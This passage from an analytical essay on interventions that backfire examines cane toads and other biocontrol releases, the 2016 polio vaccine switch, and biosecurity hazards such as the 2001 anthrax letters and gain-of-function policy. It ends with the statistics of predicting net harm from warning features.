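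Permanence makes any harm larger, but it also makes benefits last. It turns a good decision into a bad one only when the possible harm is large enough. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, point out that released insects are risky because they breed and disperse on their own, and that the same traits let them control a weed for decades without further work.

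When an action can't be corrected afterwards, testing it beforehand can serve as a substitute. In the first example, a perfect test that delayed the release by two years would mean losing two years of benefits but preventing all the damage, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 × 48 = +432. Being able to remove the insect later has about the same expected value.

### Cane toads in Queensland

From the 1880s, sugar growers in Queensland lost crops to white grubs, native beetle larvae that eat cane roots. The Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations spent about 25 years trying insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and other remedies, but the promising ones cost too much or were hard to get. In 1932 one of its scientists heard at a conference in Puerto Rico that a large American toad was clearing beetles from the island's cane fields. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in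 Australia*, the Bureau's Reginald Mungomery caught 102 of the toads in Hawaii in June 1935, bred them on a research farm and released 2,400 on 19 August, about eight weeks after he got back.

The Bureau had tested its other remedies carefully but seems not to have tested the toad. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* notes that nobody studied the toad's likely effect on the environment or established that it would eat the beetles. There was already reason to doubt that it could. Miller's *Toad Army Lands* (2012) quotes a 1935 Rockhampton newspaper explaining that the Puerto Rican beetle returned to the soil each morning, where a toad could catch it. The Queensland greyback spent about two weeks in the trees between emerging and laying its eggs.

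Beekeepers worried about the cane toad from the start, but only one scientist objected in public. Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the toad might become "as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that his peers called him pessimistic and accused him of "an incurable bias". In late 1935 he persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. Growers and the Queensland government then lobbied the prime minister, who lifted the ban in September 1936.

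The ban may already have come too late, though historians of the episode tend to dwell on that reversal. Thousands of young toads were living around Gordonvale and Innisfail by then, and the ban only stopped new releases. The August decision to release the toads mattered most, and nobody outside the Bureau had much time to question it.

The toads had no noticeable effect on the beetles, which growers now control with pesticides. The toads have spread across northern Australia, where their poison kills native predators that try to eat them. Their front was advancing west at an estimated 40 to 60 kilometres a year. In 2010 the Australian government said that a way to control them nationwide was unlikely ever to exist. Biologists did not publish the first survey of the damage until 1975. The size of the harm is still uncertain because it is hard to separate the toads' effects from natural variation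 in ecosystems that few people had studied before the toads arrived.

The release may have hurt the sugar crop it was meant to protect, as well as harming native wildlife. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant rise in sugar production after the toads came. They suggest that the toads ate some of the ants that prey on the beetles, poisoned lizards that also eat the beetles, and let crop-eating rodents multiply.

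### The same moth in Australia and Florida

One reason for the enthusiasm was a recent success. In 1926 Australian officials had released an Argentinian moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat prickly pear, an introduced cactus that had overrun large areas of farmland. The moth brought the cactus under control, and nobody has had reason to regret the moth's release.

In 1957 officials released the same moth on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears that farmers regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, on its own or in shipments of nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. Both releases were irreversible, and the moth spread after each, but Australia has no native cacti, whereas the Americas have many. The planners could have learned this from a botanist before either release.

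The rosy wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*, is a worse case than the moth in Florida. Farmers on many Pacific islands were losing crops to the giant African snail, so officials brought in the wolfsnail from the southeastern United States to eat it, starting with Hawaii in 1955 and reaching Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977. But the wolfsnail eats many kinds of snail, and on Moorea it attacked the native *Partula* tree snails. Within about ten years, all seven of the island's *Partula* species had disappeared from the wild. There is little evidence that the wolfsnail controlled the giant African snail.

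Biologists had taken some of the *Partula* species into captivity before the last wild snails died, and zoos have since returned snails to the islands. Without those captive snails, the loss of these species would have been permanent.

Diet is a common factor in these cases, and Strong and Pemberton (2001) make a similar point about the black carp, a fish used against pest snails in American catfish ponds. The carp eats many kinds of mollusc, which puts the rich native fauna of the Mississippi basin at great risk. The insects they consider safest have a narrow diet and attack weeds with no close native relatives.

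### How often insects released against weeds do damage

People have released hundreds of insect species to control weeds, and most of those releases are as hard to undo as the toad and wolfsnail releases that dominate popular accounts. Pemberton (2000), in *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control*, looked at 117 organisms that had become established in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them, all insects, had begun to use a total of 41 native plant species. Of those plants, 36 belonged to the same genus as the target weed, 4 belonged to closely allied genera, and only one was unrelated.

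Suckling and Sforza reviewed 512 organisms released around the world up to 2012 to control weeds, and graded how much their feeding harmed other plants.

| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Organisms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 469 | 91.6% |
| Occasional feeding, or damage from which the plants recover | 39 | 7.6% |
| Decline or reduced reproduction of a plant population | 4 | 0.8% |

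The four harmful insects attacked cacti and thistles in North America and the Caribbean. Nobody had planned for two of them to reach the places where they did harm.

Some of the 512 died out soon after release and could not have done harm, so the rate among established insects is somewhat higher. Harm may also go unrecorded if nobody looks for it. Suckling and Sforza think people would notice a declining plant population, which is plausible for a crop or a showy thistle but less so for an obscure herb on a remote hillside. They found little good evidence about indirect effects, such as one weed replacing another. The worst of the four cases could still get much worse, because about 87 native cactus species grow within the moth's possible range.

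Even if the true rate were several times higher, most of these irreversible releases would not have caused serious damage. The alternative is seldom harmless either. In one of the conservation trials described earlier, herbicide sprayed on invasive plants also killed native wildflowers. Nearly all releases in this field are irreversible, so irreversibility doesn't help distinguish the good ones from the bad. Diet and the presence of close relatives are much better predictors, and researchers can check both before a release.

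### Host-range testing and its error rate

In host-range testing, researchers offer the insect a series of plants in quarantine and record whether it feeds, lays eggs and completes its life cycle on each. They start with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones, on the theory that related plants share the chemistry and structure an insect looks for. They also check what the insect eats in the wild in its home range.

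Researchers have gradually adopted stricter tests for insects they plan to release against weeds. Until 1960 they either did no tests or checked only that an insect would spare crops. Over the next thirty years they also tested insects on relatives of the weed, but usually ones from the insect's own region. They did not regularly include native plants from the country of planned release until about 1990.

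*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) compared what researchers had expected with what happened. Of 457 organisms released by 2008, 60 later attacked plants they were not meant to attack, in 132 distinct cases.

| Cases of attack on other plants | Number |
|---|---|
| Predicted, or predictable from information available before release | 70 |
| Not predicted, and nobody had tested the plant | 58 |
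| Not predicted, although researchers had tested the plant and judged it safe | 4 |
| Total | 132 |

Hinz and colleagues put the false negative rate at less than 1 percent because they divide the four false negatives by all 1,517 releases. That makes the test look better than it is, since most releases led to no attack that a test could have missed. The forecasts missed 62 of the 132 real attacks, or 47 percent. Among attacks on tested plants, they missed 4 of 74, or about 5 percent. The test is therefore fairly reliable for the plants it is used on, and the main danger is leaving a plant untested.

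The category "predictable" is also generous, because it includes a case that researchers misjudged before release. Before releasing the weevil *Larinus carlinae* in Canada in 1990, researchers tested it in cages on five native thistles and concluded that it was unlikely to attack native thistles. It later attacked several, including a threatened species. Hinz and colleagues class the attacks as predictable because surveys in Europe had found the weevil on several related genera, though they grant that nobody foresaw the extent.

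A correct forecast doesn't prevent harm if nobody minds the predicted result. American officials considering another thistle weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, in the 1960s cared about crops and rangeland. Researchers tested it on a single native thistle. The release went ahead, and the weevil now reduces the growth of at least two native thistle populations.

Newer releases have a better record. Among those made between 1961 and 1990, 54 percent of attacks fell on untested plants, compared with 16 percent among those made from 1991 to 2008. The share of organisms that could live permanently on the wrong plant fell from 12 percent before 1960 to 1 percent in the last period. (Newer releases have had less time to do damage, so part of the improvement may not last.)

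Tests can also overstate the danger of releasing an insect, because a hungry insect in a cage will eat plants it ignores outdoors. In South Africa, three beetle species intended to control invasive nightshades also developed on aubergines in the laboratory. Researchers released them anyway, partly because none had ever been a pest of aubergines in its native range. One of the three now does heavy damage to its target weed, and its only known attack on aubergines was in one private garden. Nobody can count how many safe insects such tests have kept in quarantine, because nobody has seen what those insects would eat after a release.

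A test like this would have shown that the toad eats almost anything, which should have been enough to stop its release. But the worst harm to wildlife was to the animals that ate the toad, and a test of the toad's diet would not have covered that.

### The 2016 polio vaccine switch

A withdrawal can be as hard to undo as a release. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children shed and pass on. Where many people lack immunity, the virus can circulate for months, mutate and regain the ability to paralyse. Until 2016 the standard oral vaccine contained all three types of poliovirus. The last case of wild type 2 was in 1999, so the only remaining type 2 paralysis came from the vaccine.

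In April 2016, 155 countries and territories, almost all of them within two weeks, replaced the trivalent oral polio vaccine with a version containing only types 1 and 3. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' own account, explains why they switched together. If some countries had stopped later than others, they would have gone on producing mutated type 2 virus, which could have spread to places where young children no longer had protection against it.

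The withdrawal quickly became harder to reverse. The number of children who had never received the live type 2 vaccine grew every month. The main tool for stopping an outbreak was a stockpile of that vaccine, which could start new outbreaks wherever a campaign missed too many children. Manufacturers had also stopped producing the vaccine in bulk under strict rules for containing type 2 virus.

In *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) reviewed the results for the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that had organised the switch. In the eight years after the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. From January 2010 to April 2016, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries. Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase, but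 the earlier period was shorter, so the yearly rate rose roughly eightfold, from about 50 cases to about 410.

### The conditions for going ahead

Unlike the Queensland sugar scientists, GPEI had published conditions for the switch in advance. Molodecky and Sutter checked each condition.

| Condition | Met? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Yes | Certified in September 2015 |
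| New vaccine licensed and in good supply | Yes | No shortages |
| All countries stop using the old vaccine together | Yes | A few finished in May |
| No lasting outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2 virus | No | Nigeria reported one on 28 April 2016 |
| Surveillance able to find such outbreaks | No | Seven were spreading undetected |
| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's routine programme | No | 49 countries had none available |
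| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | No | 519 million doses instead of the planned 750 million |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | No | Countries could not carry out the planned campaigns |
| Remaining old vaccine destroyed within three months | No | Several countries still had some |
| Routine vaccination up 10 percent a year in the riskiest countries | No | Little progress |

(The injected vaccine contains killed virus. It protects a child from paralysis and can't start an outbreak, but it does less than the oral vaccine to stop the virus from spreading.)

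The conditions that GPEI met were mostly about products, certificates and dates. It missed nearly all the conditions that would have limited the damage if something went wrong. Some of these shortfalls were clear beforehand. By 2015 planners knew they would not have enough injected vaccine, and they went ahead with about half the doses they needed.

The decision rule partly hid others. Countries said they needed a year to prepare, so in April 2015 GPEI's advisers told them to plan firmly for April 2016. An outbreak that persisted during the six months before September 2015 would have postponed the switch. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues concede that it was unclear what would happen if one was found between October and April. The rule was therefore weakest in the last months before the switch, when information would have been most current.

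### The early verdict of success

Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues called the switch a "monumental public health achievement". That was true of the logistics, since all 155 countries and territories had stopped using the old vaccine by 12 May 2016. Sutter's *Study shows "the switch" was a success* relied on better evidence, an analysis of stool and sewage samples from 112 countries in the first 15 months after the switch, which showed that type 2 vaccine virus had disappeared rapidly from most places. But Sutter warned that outbreaks in Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Horn of Africa were proving hard to stop.

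Two years after the switch, only four countries had reported infections. Cases then rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. An evaluator who stopped early would have missed nearly all the harm. The same was true of the reformulation of OxyContin.

Sutter, who appears in both documents, had been responsible for the switch policy at the World Health Organization. In 2024 he and Molodecky wrote that "the switch was a failure". He deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but someone who designed a policy may also find it easier to blame its execution, as he and Molodecky largely do in the evaluation.

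### Would the old vaccine have done less harm?

Keeping the old vaccine would also have paralysed children, because the oral vaccine very occasionally paralyses the child who receives it or a close contact, even when it causes no outbreak. Molodecky and Sutter estimate 200 to 400 such cases a year for all three types together. GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 percent of them to type 2. It also gives a figure of about 200 cases a year, which could refer either to type 2 alone or to all three types.

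A rough comparison can allow for both readings. Type 2 caused 76 cases a year if it accounted for 38 percent of the 200, and all 200 on the higher reading. Adding the 50 a year from outbreaks gives 126 to 250 cases a year, or about 1,000 to 2,000 over eight years. The outbreaks after the switch paralysed more than 3,300 people. On these figures, the switch led to roughly 1,300 to 2,300 additional cases, which is still a backfire but much smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

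The estimate assumes that outbreaks would have stayed at their earlier level if the old vaccine had remained in use. They might have become more common, because GPEI expected to hold fewer preventive campaigns. The switch would have broken even only if outbreaks without it had become about four to seven times as common as before, which seems unlikely but possible. The new vaccine may also have prevented some cases of types 1 and 3, which the calculation leaves out.

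Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame poor outbreak response. Pakistan and Syria stopped their first outbreaks quickly with large campaigns, while Nigeria and the Congo did not. In the fourth year, 42 percent of detections came from areas that the country's recent campaigns had left out, and for 44 percent the next campaign came more than three months after notification. Some countries waited for a more stable type 2 vaccine, which arrived in 2021. That vaccine has helped, but it had also started at least 15 outbreaks by May 2024. In the Congo, 22 of 26 separate strains came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country.

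This explains how the harm happened, but it doesn't justify the decision to switch. The ability to stop outbreaks was one of the published conditions, and the switch has to be judged as people could carry it out, against no switch. Planners had expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer after that. The number that came from the old vaccine was close to their forecast, but they wrongly assumed that countries would stop them. GPEI acknowledges shortcomings before and after the switch, and adds that immunity in some places was lower than it had estimated. It reports that cases fell by about 60 percent between 2020 and 2023.

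### Advice for the next withdrawal

GPEI still plans to withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 after it eradicates the remaining wild virus. A mistake then could be far worse, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, while type 2 paralyses about one in 2,000. A type 1 outbreak would therefore paralyse about ten times as many people as a type 2 outbreak of the same size.

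Molodecky and Sutter want manufacturers to keep making the oral vaccines for at least five years after the withdrawal, with looser containment rules in the meantime, so that countries could resume using them. They also advise GPEI to commission a backup plan from critics. Commissioning criticism may be necessary because a lone objector is easy to dismiss, as Froggatt's treatment in 1935 suggests.

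Another recommendation is to define failure in advance, review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years. In 2016 nobody had defined failure, so nobody was obliged to change course when cases reached a particular number. The choice of measure matters more than the date of the verdict. After two years the total number of cases still looked reassuring, so a verdict based on it would probably have been favourable. If failure had been defined as any outbreak lasting more than six months, the problems in Nigeria and the Congo would have been flagged much earlier.

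Finally, they suggest withdrawing the vaccine in phases, first in Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, then in South-East Asia, and last in Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean. Virus from countries still using the vaccine could then reach countries that had stopped, which is the danger the 2016 planners wanted to avoid. High coverage with the injected vaccine would limit the damage. In Egypt, where more than 95 percent of children receive their routine vaccines, type 2 virus turned up in sewage for about two years but paralysed nobody.

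But starting with the safest regions is more useful for protecting children than for informing planners. The Americas and most of Europe had very few cases after 2016, so a phased switch that began there would have looked like a success, and GPEI would have learned little about what was going to happen in Nigeria or the Congo.

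## Biosecurity work that creates or publicises the danger

After the 2016 polio vaccine switch, health officials had to fight outbreaks with a live vaccine that could start new ones. This is an example of hazard creation, in which the work makes, holds or publicises the danger it should guard against. Hazard creation differs from an ordinary side effect because the harm is of the same kind that the programme exists to prevent. For example, the theft of anthrax from a laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine would be hazard creation, while a fever caused by the vaccine would be a side effect.

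A biosecurity programme can create a hazard by making or keeping something dangerous, or it can alert hostile people to a danger they had overlooked. Some of this is hard to avoid, because researchers usually need the germ to test a vaccine against it, and a government that wants money for defence has to explain what it fears.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or might spread. An attention hazard arises when people highlight a dangerous idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing, so a public discussion of a country's worst vulnerabilities can save them a long search.

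Bostrom accepted that studying a risk could do more harm than good. He hoped that most such work reduces the risk, but he did not try to measure how often it helps or does harm.

### Al-Qaeda's 1999 memo

The clearest evidence of an attention hazard in biosecurity is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, on 15 April 1999. A journalist found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, and he wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. The two men started a weapons programme the next month.

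René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population.

In his memoirs, the former CIA director George Tenet instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. Both accounts could be partly right, since the attack also frightened Western officials and may have reached al-Zawahiri through their speeches. But Pita and Gunaratna also report that al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for such weapons. If so, the group was already interested, and the warnings can at most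 have steered it towards particular weapons, which would still be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

The memo is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri believed, because he was writing privately to a colleague. It is weaker evidence of what caused the programme, because he may have misremembered, and the enemy's apparent fear helped his case for the project. Nobody can tell from one memo whether al-Qaeda would have turned to these weapons a year or two later even without any warnings.

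The programme also achieved very little, so the documented harm is a failed attempt. Its budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. The first scientist it recruited could not get the material he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon a laboratory in Kandahar when American-led forces invaded in October 2001.

(Al-Zawahiri had picked up the idea that these weapons were simple to make, and his own programme found them very difficult. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so that part of the warnings may not count as an information hazard at all. An exaggerated warning might even lure a group into a project that fails, though it would be reckless to rely on this.)

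Public warnings can also save lives. Nobody knows the real figures for the 1990s, but suppose that without warnings there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, for an expected loss of 20 lives a year. Warnings raise the chance to 3 percent, but they also persuade the government to stockpile medicine, which halves the deaths in an attack. The expected loss falls to 0.03 × 500 = 15 lives a year. In this example, warnings would do net harm only if they more than doubled the chance of an attack.

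Secrecy is also dangerous. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. But a government can often get money for medicine by briefing legislators in private, so a televised demonstration probably adds more to the hazard than to the defence.

### The anthrax letters

Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to New York and Washington. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax that autumn and five died.

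The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care, and the Justice Department announced in February 2010 that he had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, so the case was never tested in court. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011) report in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* that he maintained his innocence until his death.

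A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, then spent 18 months reviewing the laboratory work. It agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain of anthrax. But it found that nobody could establish where the spores came from using the scientific evidence alone, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work, the Associated Press (2011) reported.

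These reservations matter because the flask is the main scientific link between the letters and a biodefence laboratory. If the FBI identified the right flask but the wrong man, somebody else with access to biodefence material killed five people, and the case that biodefence work created the hazard is just as strong. That case is much weaker if the FBI was also wrong about the flask. The deaths are documented, and biodefence work is their probable but unproven source.

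Al-Qaeda's leaders had a motive and more than two years to get a biological weapon, but they failed largely because they could not get the right material or people with the right skills. According to the FBI, Ivins already had the material and the skills through his job. Pita and Gunaratna judged that small independent cells would have almost no way to get such a weapon except ready-made, from a state's weapons programme or a biodefence laboratory. Al-Qaeda tried and failed to recruit scientists with access to collections of germs, so good security can keep this kind of hazard from causing harm.

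### More laboratories after 2001

The American government responded to the attacks of 2001 by spending much more on biodefence, and agencies and universities built many new laboratories for dangerous pathogens. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, this was an odd response, because it gave more people the access he had. Suppose 1,000 people have access to dangerous pathogens and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing them in a given year. That would mean one attack a century on average, or one a decade if 10,000 people had access and the individual risk stayed the same.

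However, better staff screening can lower the risk each employee poses, and extra laboratories can speed up diagnosis and vaccine research in an epidemic. The added danger of an insider attack is an expected harm, meaning that people infer it from a plausible mechanism but have not observed it.

### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. They and other H5N1 researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in research, which lasted until early 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it is usually called gain-of-function research. The dispute was partly about information, since showing that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it, but the virus itself was also a new hazard.

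American rules have changed repeatedly since then.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The government adopts a policy on "dual use" research, whose results could also help someone make a weapon |
| 2014 | It pauses funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | It ends the pause and adopts guidance for reviewing such proposals |
| 2024 | The White House extends special reviews to more studies |
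| 2025 | An executive order suspends federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research |
| 2026 | A new policy bans federal funding for the dangerous kind and sends uncertain cases to a review body |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, defines an experiment as dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of serious harm to society, for instance to public health or farming. Researchers judge their own proposals first, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report no danger. If the rules are broken, the institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

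The government had not yet put this finer sorting into effect by mid-November. In July the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, announced that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own instructions (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). In mid-November Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for those instructions, so the pause still covered projects that reviewers may eventually approve.

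The best argument for the research is that viruses mutate in the wild anyway, outside any safety controls. If scientists know which changes make a virus more dangerous, they can watch for them and start on vaccines before an outbreak. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) that the broad ban will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's strategy chief, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The argument is strongest when an experiment answers a question that safer methods can't and somebody is ready to act on the answer.

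The best argument against such research is that an accident could start an epidemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long called for more oversight because the work could cause a pandemic, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A laboratory worker who catches a contagious virus can spread it outside the laboratory. Anthrax, by contrast, very rarely passes from one person to another, so even a deliberate attack in 2001 ended at 22 cases.

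Even a tiny chance of starting a pandemic can outweigh a lot of good work. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting one that kills 10 million people. That amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it amounts to one. As with a funder's long run of successful projects, a clean safety record isn't enough to establish which probability is right.

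Estimates of the benefits are just as sensitive to small numbers. If natural pandemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year, research that reduced the toll by half a percent would save 1,000 lives a year and offset even the higher risk. Disagreements about the research are often about quantities this small, which nobody has measured.

The Covid-19 pandemic has made the argument more heated. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the 2024 rules partly to concern about American-funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. It is still disputed whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Proof of a laboratory origin would turn the largest expected harm in this field into a documented one, but it would not by itself show that enhancement was to blame, because a virus that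 researchers have only collected can also escape.

### Could the ban backfire?

The 2026 ban might raise the risk of an accident if a less careful laboratory takes up an experiment that American scientists stop. The ban covers only federally funded work, and the government concedes that stopping the rest would take new legislation. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) cites a World Health Organization warning that many countries still lack rules for such research. The policy partly guards against work moving to such laboratories by requiring institutions that receive federal money to report privately funded research of this kind every year, but the requirement does not reach laboratories with no American funding.

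The rules may also stop the wrong experiments. Lipsitch gave the 2024 version an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024) but was less sure about its successor. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that agencies could implement the new rules in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

### Biodefence as a whole

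Biodefence also includes vaccines, medicine stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks. Showing that the whole field does net harm would require estimating how many lives these have saved, including in attacks that were never attempted because they looked unlikely to work, which nobody can observe. Five deaths in 2001 and a failed programme in Afghanistan are a small harm compared with the good that even one effective vaccine could do in an epidemic. Only a pandemic that began in a laboratory would be harmful enough to outweigh the benefits by itself, and research that helped to contain a natural pandemic could do just as much good.

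The total is also a poor guide to what to fund. Suppose that each year vaccines, stockpiles and detection save an expected 3,000 lives, and experiments on enhanced pathogens cause an expected 1,000 deaths. Biodefence then saves 2,000 lives a year on balance, but it would save 3,000 without those experiments. An official who knew only that the field does good overall would keep funding the experiments.

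## How well these features predict net harm

The main weakness of the record on backfires is that collecting famous disasters selects on the outcome, so the record doesn't show how common each feature is among interventions that went well. Five deaths drew attention to the danger inside biodefence laboratories, but few people write about laboratories where nothing happened. Similarly, few people would have heard of the cane toad if it had eaten the beetles and left everything else alone.

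Suppose 200 of 1,000 interventions backfire, a base rate of 20 percent, and 160 of those 200 (80 percent) share a feature. If half of the other 800 also have it, 160 of the 560 interventions with the feature backfire, or 29 percent. If only a tenth of the other 800 have it, 160 of the 240 with the feature backfire, or 67 percent.

The base rate matters just as much. In the crime prevention reviews, 3.4 percent of results were significantly harmful. At that rate, 34 of the 1,000 interventions would backfire, and about 27 of those would have the feature. If half of the other 966 also had it, only about 5 percent of the interventions with the feature would backfire.

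| Base rate | Feature among backfires | Feature among the rest | Chance of backfire with the feature | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 3.4% | 80% | 50% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 3.4% | 80% | 10% | 22% | 0.8% |

A 5 percent chance of net harm can still be worth knowing about, because it is nearly four times the risk for an intervention without the feature. If two projects are otherwise equal, a funder should choose the one without it. But about 19 in 20 projects with the feature do no net harm, so the feature alone doesn't show that a project is probably harmful.

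Whether a 5 percent chance of backfiring is too high depends on how much harm a backfire would do. At the 3.4 percent base rate, a portfolio does net harm if the average backfire is more than about 28 times as large as the average benefit. For projects with the feature, that threshold falls to about 18 times.

Looking for five features instead of one makes false alarms more likely. If each feature appears independently in 30 percent of harmless interventions, 83 percent of harmless interventions have at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). So the presence of at least one warning sign would be almost no evidence that a project does net harm.

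### Grading the five features

Nobody has the numbers to do this calculation for any of the five features. The grades below instead reflect how well a few comparisons support each feature as a predictor. Some compare similar interventions, and others compare places where the same intervention gave people more or less reason to react.

| Feature | Best comparison | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
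| Worse replacement | States with more and less OxyContin misuse; other painkiller restrictions where heroin was just as available | Deaths rose with exposure to the new pill, but some of the other restrictions seem to have reduced overdoses | Moderate |
| Reason to resist | Forest plots near and far from woodpeckers; two Philippine anti-poverty programmes | People did damage where they had a motive and could act in time | Moderate |
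| Irreversible step | 512 organisms released against weeds, nearly all of them permanently | Four did serious recorded damage | Weak for how often harm occurs |
| Unmeasured harm | None between programmes with and without it | Very common among harmless programmes | Weak |
| Hazard creation | None | One probable case with five deaths and one failed weapons programme | Very weak |

The OxyContin research is the most rigorous work in the table. Economists compared states and showed that the new pill probably increased heroin deaths, so replacing a drug with a worse one is a real danger. But every state got the same pill, so for prediction the whole country counts as only one intervention that had the feature and probably backfired. The monitoring schemes and clinic laws are several more interventions with the feature, and their results were mixed.

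Evidence from two unrelated fields supports the "reason to resist" feature, though nobody has shown net harm in either field. Both this feature and the existence of a substitute fit the cases better in a narrower form. A motive combined with a chance to act in time fits better than a motive alone, and a sudden, complete withdrawal fits better than the existence of a substitute. But people added these conditions after seeing the outcomes, so a good fit is expected, and new cases are needed to test whether the conditions predict net harm.

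Nearly all weed-control releases are irreversible, so a fairer test would compare how often permanent and revocable policies backfire across many fields. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

Hazard creation has a low grade because evidence is lacking, which doesn't mean the danger is small. If laboratory work caused one pandemic a century, records from most decades would show no difference between laboratories that enhance pathogens and those that don't.

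### Lists of causes and checklists

Several groups of researchers have looked for warning signs more systematically. *A scoping review of unintended harm associated with public health interventions* (2014), by Allen-Scott and colleagues, began with 2,490 titles and ended with 26 articles, from which they drew five underlying factors:

- The evidence was limited or poor.
- Preventing one extreme led to another, which they call a boomerang effect.
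- Planners did not engage the community.
- The programme ignored root causes.
- A richer country carried out its programme in a poorer one.

All 26 articles discussed harm, so the sample is again selected on the outcome. A vaccination campaign that foreign donors design and run in a poor country has at least one of the five factors even if it saves thousands of lives. The boomerang effect is partly a description of the harm itself, so it is hard to spot in advance.

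The doctoral thesis that includes this review, *Public Health Interventions and Harmful Unintended Consequences* (Scott, 2014), also applied Merton's five causes, such as ignorance and error, to programmes that focus on body weight. Together with two additions, reductionism and false premises, they helped to explain the harm. Scott then used the resulting framework to examine the practice of treating people for malaria on the presumption that they have it. But both analyses started from harm that people already knew about, and explaining such harm is much easier than predicting it.

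Welsh and Rocque named three leading explanations for the 22 harmful crime prevention studies: theory failure, where the idea behind the programme is wrong; implementation failure, where staff carry it out badly; and deviancy training, where young offenders who are put together encourage each other to offend. Planners can't be certain of either of the first two before the programme starts, though they can look for weak evidence or untrained staff. They can more easily check for the conditions of deviancy training, because they know whether the programme will put young offenders together. To test whether any of the three predicts harm, researchers would also have to count how often each occurred in the other 552 studies.

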